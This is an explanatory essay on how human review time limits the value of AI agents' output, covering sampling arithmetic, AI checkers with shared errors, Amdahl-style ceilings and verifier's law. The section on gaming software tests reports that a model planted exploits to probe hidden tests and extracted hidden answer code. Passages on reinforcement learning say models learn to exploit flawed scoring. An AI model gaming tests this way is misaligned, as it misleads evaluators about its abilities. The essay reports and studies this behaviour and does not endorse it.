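Agents left to themselves tend to check their work late. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 single-agent runs on 45 command-line tasks. The agents did almost no checking early on and most of it just before they finished. Among the third of runs with the least checking, 36 percent passed, compared with 74 percent among the third with the most. This doesn't prove that more checking would have helped, since an agent that gets stuck may never reach the stage where it would normally check.

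Giving the parts to different agents can create problems. When Shen and colleagues tested six ways of dividing tasks among several agents, the agents did two to five times as much off-track work as a single agent, and nearly all of it repeated what another agent had already tried. Agents that had just received a part also made up to 2.3 times as many tool errors in their first two steps as they did later, apparently because they lacked background. A person who takes over one part of a project has the same difficulty, so the interface has to supply the background they need.

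When nobody can plan the parts of a task in advance, a person can still review progress at intervals. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) describe a system for mathematics and machine learning in which an agent runs experiments for hours or days and keeps a running report. The researcher reads the report from time to time and changes the plan if necessary. This limits how long the agent can pursue a bad idea, a tendency they list as a known weakness. They also say that a high degree of certainty still requires rigorous human review, so the periodic reviews don't replace the final check.

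### Sampling

For a large batch of similar, independent items, a reviewer can check a random sample. If a share *ε* of the items is bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones all pass is (1 − *ε*)^*n*. To be 95 percent confident that the share is below *ε*, the reviewer needs enough passes in a row to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

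That means 59 passes to show that fewer than 5 percent of the items are bad, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. The formula doesn't depend on batch size. If an AI writes 100,000 product descriptions and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes 5,000 hours, while checking a sample of 299 takes 15. A batch of a million would need the same 15 hours, so the growth exponent is zero.

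An error rate of up to 1 percent could still leave 1,000 bad descriptions among the 100,000. A shop might accept that for product descriptions but not for safety warnings. To be equally confident that no more than ten were bad, the reviewer would have to check about 24,000 of them without finding a fault. The sample also has to be drawn at random from the batch being judged. If the shop changes to a new model, or starts selling medicines instead of shoes, the old sample is weak evidence of the new error rate.

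A single long piece of work doesn't divide into independent items in this way. If a reviewer checks 299 random lines of a 100,000-line program and finds nothing wrong, the program could still contain hundreds of faulty lines, and one may be enough to make it useless. If there is exactly one, a reviewer who reads a tenth of the program has only a 10 percent chance of seeing it, and might not recognise it if it is wrong only in combination with another line.

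A firm could sample whole tasks instead, but few firms have enough long ones, and checking 299 month-long tasks at a checking ratio of 0.1 would take about 5,000 hours. Sampling therefore works best for large amounts of short work. It suits long projects only when someone can break them into separate pieces, like the entries in a catalogue.

### Checking by other AI models

An AI model can read a long output without using human time. If its judgment were reliable enough, people could stop checking the outputs it approved, and V(*t*) would hardly grow. Two papers from October 2026 tested how much AI checking improves performance on long agent tasks.

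*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used the same model to do the work and to check it. The model attempted each task ten times. One copy then looked for evidence where the attempts disagreed, and another searched for errors in the points they all agreed on. A third copy combined the findings, chose the best attempt and corrected it. Across five benchmarks of office and coding work, this raised the average score from 47.2 to 53.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 49.6 to 56.1 for Claude Opus 4.8.

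Checking the attempts and choosing one cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and applying the corrections cost about three times as much. The attempts themselves cost more than either, at roughly $40 for every ten, since the researchers spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 of them. Always picking the best of Claude's ten attempts would have scored 63.1. Without corrections, the system scored 53.7, achieving about 30 percent of the possible gain.

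In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead gave the checking to a separate, inexpensive model called a critic. The critic could run the agent's work but not change it, and the agent made repairs based on the critic's findings. The researchers tested seven coding models on selected tasks from two benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, adding a critic raised the average success rate by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and the cost by 13 to 25 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised the average by 3.9 to 6.6 points and the cost by at most 4 percent.

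In one task, an agent had to rewrite a program from COBOL, an old business language, in Python, and its version passed all the agent's own tests. The critic tried a transaction that took a balance below zero, and the Python program wrote a minus sign that the COBOL version would have left out. This broke the required format, and the agent was able to fix it. Having agents recheck their own work just before finishing was worse value. Designs that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish added 48 to 76 percent to the cost, and none raised success on Terminal-Bench by more than 6 points.

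With the best single review, about 35 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks still failed, compared with 45 percent without a critic. More rounds of review helped only a little. In one design, success rose from 62.7 percent after one round to 65.6 percent after two and 66.1 percent after four. At this level of accuracy, people still have to check every output, so AI checking mostly raises the agent's success rate *p* and does little to lower V(*t*).

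#### Errors that the agent and the checker share

Extra reviewers help most when they miss different errors. Suppose 40 of an agent's 100 outputs are wrong, and each AI reviewer approves every good output and misses a fifth of the bad ones. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, two of them will both miss only 1 in 25 bad outputs. But suppose 10 of the 40 bad outputs contain an error that every copy of the model makes, so no reviewer notices it. The table shows what share of the approved outputs would be wrong.

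| Number of AI checkers | Independent mistakes | A quarter of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 21% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 15% |

With shared errors, the share never falls below 14 percent, no matter how many checkers the firm adds. Their agreement would also be misleading, because they would all approve the outputs with the shared error.

Shared errors seem to be common. In Claude's attempts at banking, law and consulting tasks, *VeriHarness* found that 34 percent of the answers on which all ten attempts agreed were wrong. Checking improved the choice between attempts by 6.1 points on tasks where the attempts disagreed, but by only 0.6 points where they agreed. The copy that looked for shared errors never rejected an answer that all ten attempts had right. In about 70 percent of the cases where it let a shared error through, it had confirmed a correct intermediate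 result and missed the mistake in a later step. The paper also cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's errors are correlated with those of a judge from the same family.

A checker from another company might avoid some of these errors, but the evidence from *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* is mixed. The paper's critic belongs to Alibaba's Qwen family, as do two of the seven coding models. On Terminal-Bench, averaged over the four critic designs, those two models gained about 13 points and the other five about 6. On SWE-bench Verified, the two Qwen models gained about 3 points and the others about 7. Companies also train their models on much of the same text, and models from different companies may all misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

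Evidence from outside the models is better protection. Bun's reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, but the compiler and the tests did not depend on Claude's judgment. *VeriHarness* likewise had its checkers look up source files and redo calculations, and it did better than methods that only compared the attempts. It also produces a record that links each claim to its evidence and lists the points it could not settle. Such a record could save a human reviewer time by reporting some failures that would otherwise be silent, though the researchers did not measure how much time.

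Before a firm can rely on an AI checker's approval instead of reading the outputs itself, it has to have people examine a sample to find out how often the checker is wrong. Examining 300 one-hour tasks at six minutes each would take 30 hours. For month-long tasks, the same sample would take years, and both the agent and the checker would probably be out of date before the test was over.

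## Human review hours as a limit on total AI output

If people have to approve an AI's work before anyone uses it, the hours they can spend on review limit how much a firm can produce, even if its agents cost nothing and run all night.

Computer designers have a formula for limits of this kind, named after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 argued that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. Suppose a program runs for ten hours, and one of those hours consists of steps that have to happen in order. Nine processors can cut the other nine hours to one, so the program takes two hours and runs five times as fast. A million processors would still leave the hour of ordered steps, so the program can never run more than ten times as fast. If nothing can speed up a share *s* of a job, and the rest goes *k* times as fast, the total gain is

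$$S = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

As *k* grows, the gain approaches 1/*s*.

When agents do the work, checking is the part that stays slow. If a job that took a person ten hours now takes one hour to review, one reviewer can approve at most as much work as ten people used to do. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law, though the match isn't exact because checking an agent's output is a new task, not a leftover part of the old job. The ceiling is 1/*r*, where *r* is the checking ratio. Writing instructions and answering an agent's questions also take human time. If they add another 5 percent of the old hours, the ceiling drops from 10 to about 6.7.

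### Failures, longer tasks and scarce reviewers

Reviewers also spend time on outputs that fail. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* and the checking ratio is *r*, each hour of review yields *p*/*r* hours' worth of accepted work. Delegation saves time only if this figure exceeds one. At a 50 percent success rate and a checking ratio of 0.1, one reviewer can approve five people's worth of work, compared with ten if every output succeeded. Rejecting a bad output may take less time than approving a good one. If it takes half as long, the reviewer can approve 6.7 people's worth.

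Improving a model from 50 percent success to 100 percent doubles a reviewer's accepted output, which then can't rise further unless checking gets faster. Few people can review carefully all day. A reviewer who keeps to the four hours a day that Fagan allowed passes half as much work as one who reviews for eight.

The effect of longer tasks depends on the growth exponent *b*. The table shows how many people's work one reviewer could approve if the agent never failed, again assuming that a one-hour task takes six minutes to check.

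| Task length | b = 0.8 | b = 1 | b = 1.25 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 hours | 21 | 10 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 167 hours | 28 | 10 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

At a 50 percent success rate, every figure halves. With *b* at 1.5, someone who spent all their time reviewing 40-hour tasks would then approve only 0.8 times as much work as they could do by hand.

A firm's maximum output also depends on how many of its staff can review AI work. If all 100 employees can check work in their own field, a checking ratio of 0.1 lets the firm produce ten times as much as before. If only 20 know enough to approve the work, they can approve as much as 200 people would do by hand. Adding the work of the other 80, if they continue by hand, brings the firm's output to at most 2.8 times the old level.

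### A model of the gap between automating and verifying

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu, builds a theory of the whole economy on this limit. It assumes that people have a fixed amount of time and that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, if at all, because it depends on human attention and on how long mistakes take to show up.

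Work falls into four zones, depending on how much it costs to automate and how much it costs to check. Firms can safely automate work that is cheap to automate and affordable to check. The "Runaway Risk Zone" contains work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. The other two zones contain work that AI can't yet do cheaply, and people can check the results in only one of them.

The paper uses these assumptions to derive a widening gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify. It concludes that the value an economy gets from agents can't exceed what its people can verify. The widening follows almost directly from the assumptions, because the gap has to grow if the cost of doing work with agents falls exponentially and the cost of verifying it barely moves. The model is therefore not evidence about whether verification will stay expensive. How long checking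 takes relative to the work varies between kinds of work. When Sumner ported Bun, tests and a compiler kept human checking below 5 percent of the estimated time a person would have needed for the port, while even a good translation takes 20 to 50 percent as long to check as to produce.

According to the paper, firms will release unverified work instead of waiting for reviewers, because they keep the gains while other people bear part of the harm. Suppose a check costs a firm $600 and catches every bad output. One output in ten is bad and does $8,000 of damage, of which the firm pays $1,000. Skipping the check saves the firm $600 and costs it $100 on average, so the firm skips it. But the total damage averages $800 per output, which is more than the $600 check would have cost.

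If the paper is right about this, review hours limit how much verified work a firm can produce, but not how much work it releases. Suppose a firm's agents do the work of 30 people and its reviewers can check the work of only ten. The firm must either hold the rest until reviewers can check it or release it unchecked, and holding it will be harder if competitors release their own work unchecked.

The paper also predicts that the supply of good reviewers will shrink. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, so if agents take over those tasks, fewer people will gain that experience. This is plausible, but the decline would take years to show up in data.

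### Code output, review queues and delivered work

If review were limiting output, finished work should pile up waiting for review. Queues get long well before reviewers run out of hours, because work arrives unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, changes arrive at random and one person reviews them, taking an hour on average. If that person is busy a share *u* of the time, a change takes 1/(1 − *u*) hours on average from arrival to decision. When the reviewer is busy 80 percent of the time, the average is five hours. If agents produce a fifth more changes, the reviewer is busy 96 percent of the time and the average rises to 25 hours.

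GitHub records don't show such delays. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests merge faster than human ones. Many agent pull requests merged without human review in mid-2025, which fits the prediction that people release work instead of letting it wait. But by early 2026 the unreviewed share had fallen close to the level for human code, although the prediction was that it would rise.

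Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code. Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

If engineers spend as many hours on code as before, they now spend an eighth (12.5 percent) of the old time on each line, including review. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. In a personal analysis, METR researcher Kwa (2026) uses a rough estimate that AI makes code 1.83 times as long for the same job. With that correction, output rose to about 4.4 times the old level, and time per unit of work fell to 23 percent. That is close to the 27 percent checking ratio in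 GDPval, so Anthropic's engineers may be nearer to the ceiling than the raw figure suggests.

Kwa also uses the eightfold rise to test whether the rest of a researcher's job is a strict bottleneck. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as planning and communication, which AI doesn't speed up. If every piece of research needed fixed amounts of both, researchers could at most double their output by giving all their time to the other work, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code. Since researchers actually merged eight times as much, Kwa concludes that the other work isn't a strict bottleneck, and estimates that coding agents alone make researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

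That conclusion depends on the extra code being worth having, and Kwa gives examples from METR of code that was barely worth having. One is a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody would have written by hand. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI made them three times as fast at the median but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Time spent checking could explain some of that difference, and extra work of little value could explain the rest.

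### Running several agents at once

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured how many agents people run at the same time in Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other work. In one week of June 2026, about two-thirds of users at organisations other than OpenAI never ran two agents at once. At OpenAI, only 11 percent never did, and 29 percent ran five or more at once at some point.

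The median OpenAI employee ran agents for 2.5 hours on 11 June. If agents work three times as fast as people, that is 7.5 hours of human work, and checking it would take 45 minutes if checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work. Employees at the 99th percentile ran agents for a total of about 71 hours a day, which would take 21 hours a day to check on the same assumptions. Some of that running time probably went to abandoned attempts and other work that nobody had to review, but these employees can hardly be reading everything closely.

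Agent use at OpenAI then grew quickly. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that by mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This figure measures running time regardless of the work's quality, although Fortune (2026) describes it as more than three days of research output. If the agents work at three times human speed and the checking ratio is 0.1, reviewing all their work would take 93 percent of the researchers' working day. Yet the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. The actual checking ratio is therefore probably much lower than 0.1, or much of the running time produces little to check.

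Reviewers may run out of attention before they run out of hours. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally exhausted from trying to supervise several agents at once.

### Research acceleration at Anthropic

Over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team examined whether faster work by individuals at Anthropic was leading to faster progress. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the results, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

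METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The public part of the estimate is based on an index of benchmark scores, and this part falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

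Anthropic's staff report much larger gains in their own work. In a March poll, the median reported increase in output was fourfold. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) recounts that by October, staff were reporting a 12-fold speedup in informal Slack polls. Someone who works 12 times as fast spends five minutes on what used to take an hour. That is impossible if checking alone takes six minutes, so either staff spend less time checking or the polls overstate the speedup.

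Factors other than review time can explain why a 12-fold speedup would only double the rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a model's abilities depend on both better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute also stays on its old trend, labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

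Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that researchers are that much faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers speed up has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic increased this compute in proportion to the speedup, AI's share of the acceleration drops from 80 percent to less than half.

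Tadepalli also cites the OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's computing power to keep the latest models. In the formula Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times computing power to the power of 0.45. Losing 30 percent of the computing power therefore slows progress by 15 percent, and labour would have to be about 1.3 times as fast to offset that loss. But the survey compared the latest models with GPT-5.2, so it understates the gain over having no AI.

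In METR's interviews, one researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written article. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see how METR assessed human review.

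For AI research, computing power therefore explains the shortfall better than review does. Many AI experiments produce a score, so researchers can often judge a result without reading all the code behind it. METR's estimate also comes from benchmarks, which wouldn't measure problems that unchecked code causes later.

### Ways past the ceiling

Under Amdahl's law, human review limits the gain from AI only while review stays slow, and AI can speed up review too. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads every proposed change before it merges. Anthropic found that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

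Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, thinks AI already reviews code better than people do. In an interview covered in 龙's *Codex主管Tibo*, he expects checks for correctness and security to become automatic, leaving people to discuss what a change is for and whether it is worth making. The time people need for that discussion would still limit total output. Suppose the six minutes of checking for a one-hour task are four minutes of reading and testing and two minutes of deciding whether the change is what the firm wants. If AI took over the first four minutes, one person could approve 30 people's work instead of ten people's.

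A different answer to Amdahl came from John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories in 1988. Gustafson observed that people who get a bigger computer usually run bigger problems on it, and that the part that has to run in order often hardly grows. If that part takes a share *s* of the running time on a machine with *N* processors, the gain over a single processor is

$$S = s + (1-s)N$$

Suppose a job spends one hour on steps that must run in order and one hour on work shared among 100 processors. A single processor would need 101 hours instead of two, so the speedup is about 50 times. The speedup keeps growing as people add processors and enlarge the problem.

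People give agents larger jobs as models improve. Johnston and colleagues estimate that 2 percent of individual Codex users made at least one request in December 2025 for work that would take a person eight hours or more, and that 26 percent did by May 2026. But larger jobs raise the limit that review hours place on total output only if checking time grows more slowly than the work, which requires *b* to be below 1.

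One large job at Anthropic seems to have taken very little human time to check. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Even if that engineer spent the whole month on it, the human time was about 2 percent of the estimate. Measuring the error rate was easy and tested all the fixes together. But Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise have happened, so it was probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

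Organisations also accept a lot of work unchecked, and this limit doesn't apply to that work. Suppose an agent succeeds 95 percent of the time, and a reviewer checks a random fifth of its output, taking a tenth as long to check each task as a person would take to do it. The reviewer can then handle 50 people's work. About 4 percent of the work the firm uses would be faulty, which is equal to two people's full-time output. A firm might tolerate that in internal reports, but not in payment software. With an agent that succeeds half the time, about 44 percent would be faulty.

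Anthropic describes a future in which 100-person companies do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people, while humans still set directions and judge results. At the higher figure, each employee would have to judge the work of 1,000 people, which leaves ten minutes to review each month-long task.

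## Why time horizons grow fastest where answers are easy to check

Review hours limit a firm's output least when programs can do most of the checking. Software and mathematics are the clearest cases, and researchers have measured some of the longest time horizons there. Automatic scoring could explain this, because it makes models easier to train and easier to test. Models may therefore be improving more slowly at work that no program can score, or researchers may just not be measuring their progress.

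### What makes work verifiable

Verifiability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably people can tell correct output from incorrect. It depends on whether they agree on what counts as correct, how soon they get a result, what each check costs, and how hard it is to pass the check without doing the task. The ratings below are rough judgments about typical cases.

| Work | Agreed standard | Time to a verdict | Cost per check | Hard to game? |
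|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes, once people agree on the statement | Seconds to hours | A little computing | Very |
| Software patch | For behaviour, less so for quality | Minutes for tests, longer for review | Cents for tests, more for a maintainer | Fairly, if the tests are thorough |
| Market analysis | For figures, not for conclusions | Hours for figures, years for forecasts | Hours of an expert's time | Not very |
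| Research direction | Hardly | Months to years | Much of the cost of the research | Not very |

Suppose a bicycle maker asks an AI agent whether to start selling in Poland, and the agent's report forecasts 20,000 sales a year. An analyst can check the report's population and sales figures in an afternoon. Checking the forecast takes years, and even an accurate forecast may have come from poor analysis and luck. Meanwhile, a confident, well-organised report can persuade readers whether or not its reasoning is sound.

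A choice of research direction is even harder to judge. If a team spends two years on an idea and it fails, the choice may still have been a good bet, because nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out.

Even software tests are easier to game than they look. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

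### How automatic scoring speeds up training

Developers train models to do long tasks largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. A model can therefore learn more if its developers can score more attempts.

Suppose each attempt costs $1 in computing, and scoring it costs a cent with a test suite or $50 with an expert, who takes half an hour. A budget of $10,000 covers about 9,900 scored attempts with the tests but only 196 with the expert. If each attempt cost $100, the same budget would cover about 100 with the tests and 67 with the expert, so cheap scoring helps most when the attempts are cheap too.

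Task difficulty also affects how much a model learns. Common training methods compare each attempt's score with the average for the same task. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that task. With pass-or-fail scoring and a success rate of *p*, the score variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half and about 25 times smaller when *p* is 1 percent. Tasks near a model's current 50 percent horizon are therefore especially useful for training, and developers need longer tasks as the model improves. An expert may take days to write a scoring program for a week-long task, but developers can then use it for thousands of attempts.

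Mistakes in scoring slow training. If a check is wrong at random one time in five, developers need almost three times as many attempts to get an equally clear signal. Mistakes that a model can exploit do more harm, because further training makes the model better at exploiting them.

For essays or advice, developers can train a second model to predict how people would rate an output, so that people don't have to rate each one. But predicted ratings are easier to game than real ones, because the model in training may learn to produce outputs that score well and that people would not like.

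### Testing verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei calls this "verifier's law" and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei's ideal task has an agreed standard, takes seconds to check, and lets developers check many solutions at once. Scores on the task closely match the real quality of solutions, and they rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them, so a model can learn from its better failed attempts.

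One example is the search for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A computer can check whether any arrangement is valid and measure the outer hexagon. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly proposes solutions and builds on the best ones, made progress on this problem.

As broader evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also notes that it would be difficult for a hard-to-verify benchmark to become popular. That leaves few popular benchmarks of hard-to-verify work for comparison, so we can't conclude from this record that AI learns such work more slowly.

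A better test is to look for tasks that are easy to check but on which AI has improved slowly. OSWorld is a set of simple computer tasks, and a program can check whether the computer ended up in the right state. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, people succeed on about 73 percent of these tasks and take a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems in 2025 scored a little over 40 percent. By then, models could do software tasks that took people an hour.

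Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain much of AI models' poor performance on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that OSWorld's creators traced 75 percent of failures to such clicks. METR doubts that this is the whole explanation, because models also did poorly on WebArena, a benchmark where they can read a web page's underlying structure instead of a screenshot.

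Physical tasks fit the law even less well. Anyone can see whether a robot has made a cup of coffee, yet METR gave that task a horizon of only about two minutes. Each attempt takes time and equipment, so the model gets few of them.

Self-driving has a similar problem. It's usually obvious when a car has made a serious mistake, but a good car rarely makes one. If a car fails once every 100 hours, developers need about 1,000 hours of driving to observe ten failures. If they make the car twice as reliable, they need about 2,000.

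Wei partly allows for this by arguing that progress is faster in the digital world because iteration is faster. With that addition, the law is a useful rule of thumb. Easy checking speeds up learning when attempts are also easy to make and the model sometimes succeeds. The stronger prediction, that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, is hard to test because a task that AI has not solved may just need more time. However, Wei also predicted in the same essay that AI would solve problems with all five properties within the next few years.

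### Horizons in different kinds of work

METR's comparison used public scores from nine benchmarks. Where a benchmark gave results by task or difficulty level, METR fitted a curve like the one for its own software tasks. Where only an overall score was available, it assumed that success falls with task length at the same rate as on those software tasks. For Tesla's self-driving software, it used the time between failures instead.

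| Kind of work | 50 percent horizon, 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla self-driving | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

Models correctly answered more than half of the questions about hour-long videos, but longer videos did not make the questions much harder. Human viewers can also skip to the relevant part, so a video's length is a poor measure of how long the task takes.

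Computer-use horizons were about 50 times shorter than software horizons, a gap of between five and six doublings. At four months per doubling, that puts computer use about two years behind. Self-driving differs because its horizon grows more slowly, doubling every 20 months. At that rate it grows only 2.3-fold in two years, compared with 64-fold for a horizon that doubles every four months.

METR found no kind of work in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. But a program can score nearly all the benchmarks METR compared, so the comparison doesn't include a group of hard-to-check tasks. Management and nursing, which METR lists as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly missing. The results show that time horizons vary widely among checkable tasks, but not how fast they grow on tasks that are hard to check.

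#### Measurements since 2025

In 2026, *WeirdML Time Horizons* extended the comparison to 17 unusual machine-learning problems, which a program also scores. Horizons rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. Language models estimated how long the problems would take humans, and the benchmark's creator thinks these estimates are too long. For the three problems the creator also estimated, the models' estimates were three to eight times as long as the creator's. Correcting for this brings the horizons close to METR's and lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months.

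The WeirdML results also suggest that tasks that are equally easy to check can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. GPT-5's horizon was shorter when the analysis required a higher score on the same problems. The creator's explanation is that a high score may take one brilliant idea, while another task may need only a lot of routine code. Both could take a person the same amount of time, but AI would have a big advantage on the routine code.

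METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow depends on which tasks it includes. Its estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when it revised its task suite in January 2026. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

### METR's judgment-heavy tasks

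On the open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026, METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On evaluation design, Newsroom America reports that newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, are now "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Reaching this bar evidently doesn't make a design ready to use, since the staff found none of them useful.

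The result shows that the models' designs weren't good enough for METR, but not how close they came to a person's, because we don't know how often METR's staff find a colleague's design useful. Maintainers in METR's code study accepted only 68 percent of human changes, and the rate for new research ideas is probably lower.

The philosophy task does have a human comparison, though people may have an advantage if the standard is other people's ratings. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, and the task is probably based on that dataset. Once experts have rated the arguments, a program can compare a model's scores with theirs at almost no cost. Developers could also train a model on such a dataset, but it might then learn the raters' tastes instead of becoming a better judge of arguments.

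In June, METR (2026) found a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. When METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step" above Fable 5.1, it limited that judgment to verifiable tasks.

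There is too little evidence to support Faisal's conclusion that AI is improving far more slowly at work where nobody can say for sure what a good result is. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year can't be converted into a doubling time, so that progress could be slower or faster than the growth of software horizons. There are also only a few judgment tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

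### Training, selection and data

Models could have long time horizons on checkable work and disappointing results elsewhere for several reasons. They may learn checkable work faster because reinforcement learning gets more signal from it. Benchmarks may leave out work that a program can't score, so fast progress there goes unnoticed. Or developers may have more data for, and spend more money on, work that happens to be checkable, especially software, which has vast amounts of public code and many paying customers.

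#### Selection of tasks

Selection explains part of the pattern, since METR designs its tasks so that a program can score them. METR also suspects that benchmark creators choose subjects in which they expect progress soon. Suppose they build benchmarks for only three of ten kinds of work, the three where models have just begun to succeed. The average trend across those three would overstate progress across all ten, even if each benchmark were perfectly accurate.

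Weak evidence suggests that selection affects the level of horizons more than their growth. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's original tasks on a 16-point scale of messiness, meaning how much they resembled untidy real work. According to *The length of horizons*, each extra point lowered success by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted, but success improved at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks. *The length of horizons* notes that none of the tasks were very messy. A program scored them all, so the results don't show what happens when automatic scoring is impossible. The comparison also ended in early 2025, before much of the recent growth.

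#### Reinforcement learning

The timing of progress supports the training explanation. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, and links the faster pace to growing spending on reinforcement learning. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of all computing, because developers can multiply their spending quickly only while it is small. METR's November results did not show this slowdown, as horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

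However, developers also spent more on coding products and coding data during those years. To attribute the speedup to reinforcement learning with automatic scoring, researchers would need to know whether hard-to-check abilities sped up less in 2024, but they have no comparable measurements over time for those abilities.

#### Data and investment

If training data were the main cause, AI should do badly on checkable work with little data and well on hard-to-check work with a lot of it. AI's poor performance at computer use in 2025 fits the first prediction, since far more people publish their code than record their mouse clicks. WeirdML is a partial counterexample, because its problems are deliberately unusual and horizons on them still doubled about every five months. But solving them involves writing ordinary machine-learning code, which is common in training data.

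*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several popular theories about which features make tasks in METR's own suite easier for AI and found little evidence for them, so the question remains open. The analysis labelled each feature only as present or absent, which may have hidden real differences. It also counted tasks where models cheated as failures, even if the models could have solved them without cheating.

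#### Evidence that would separate them

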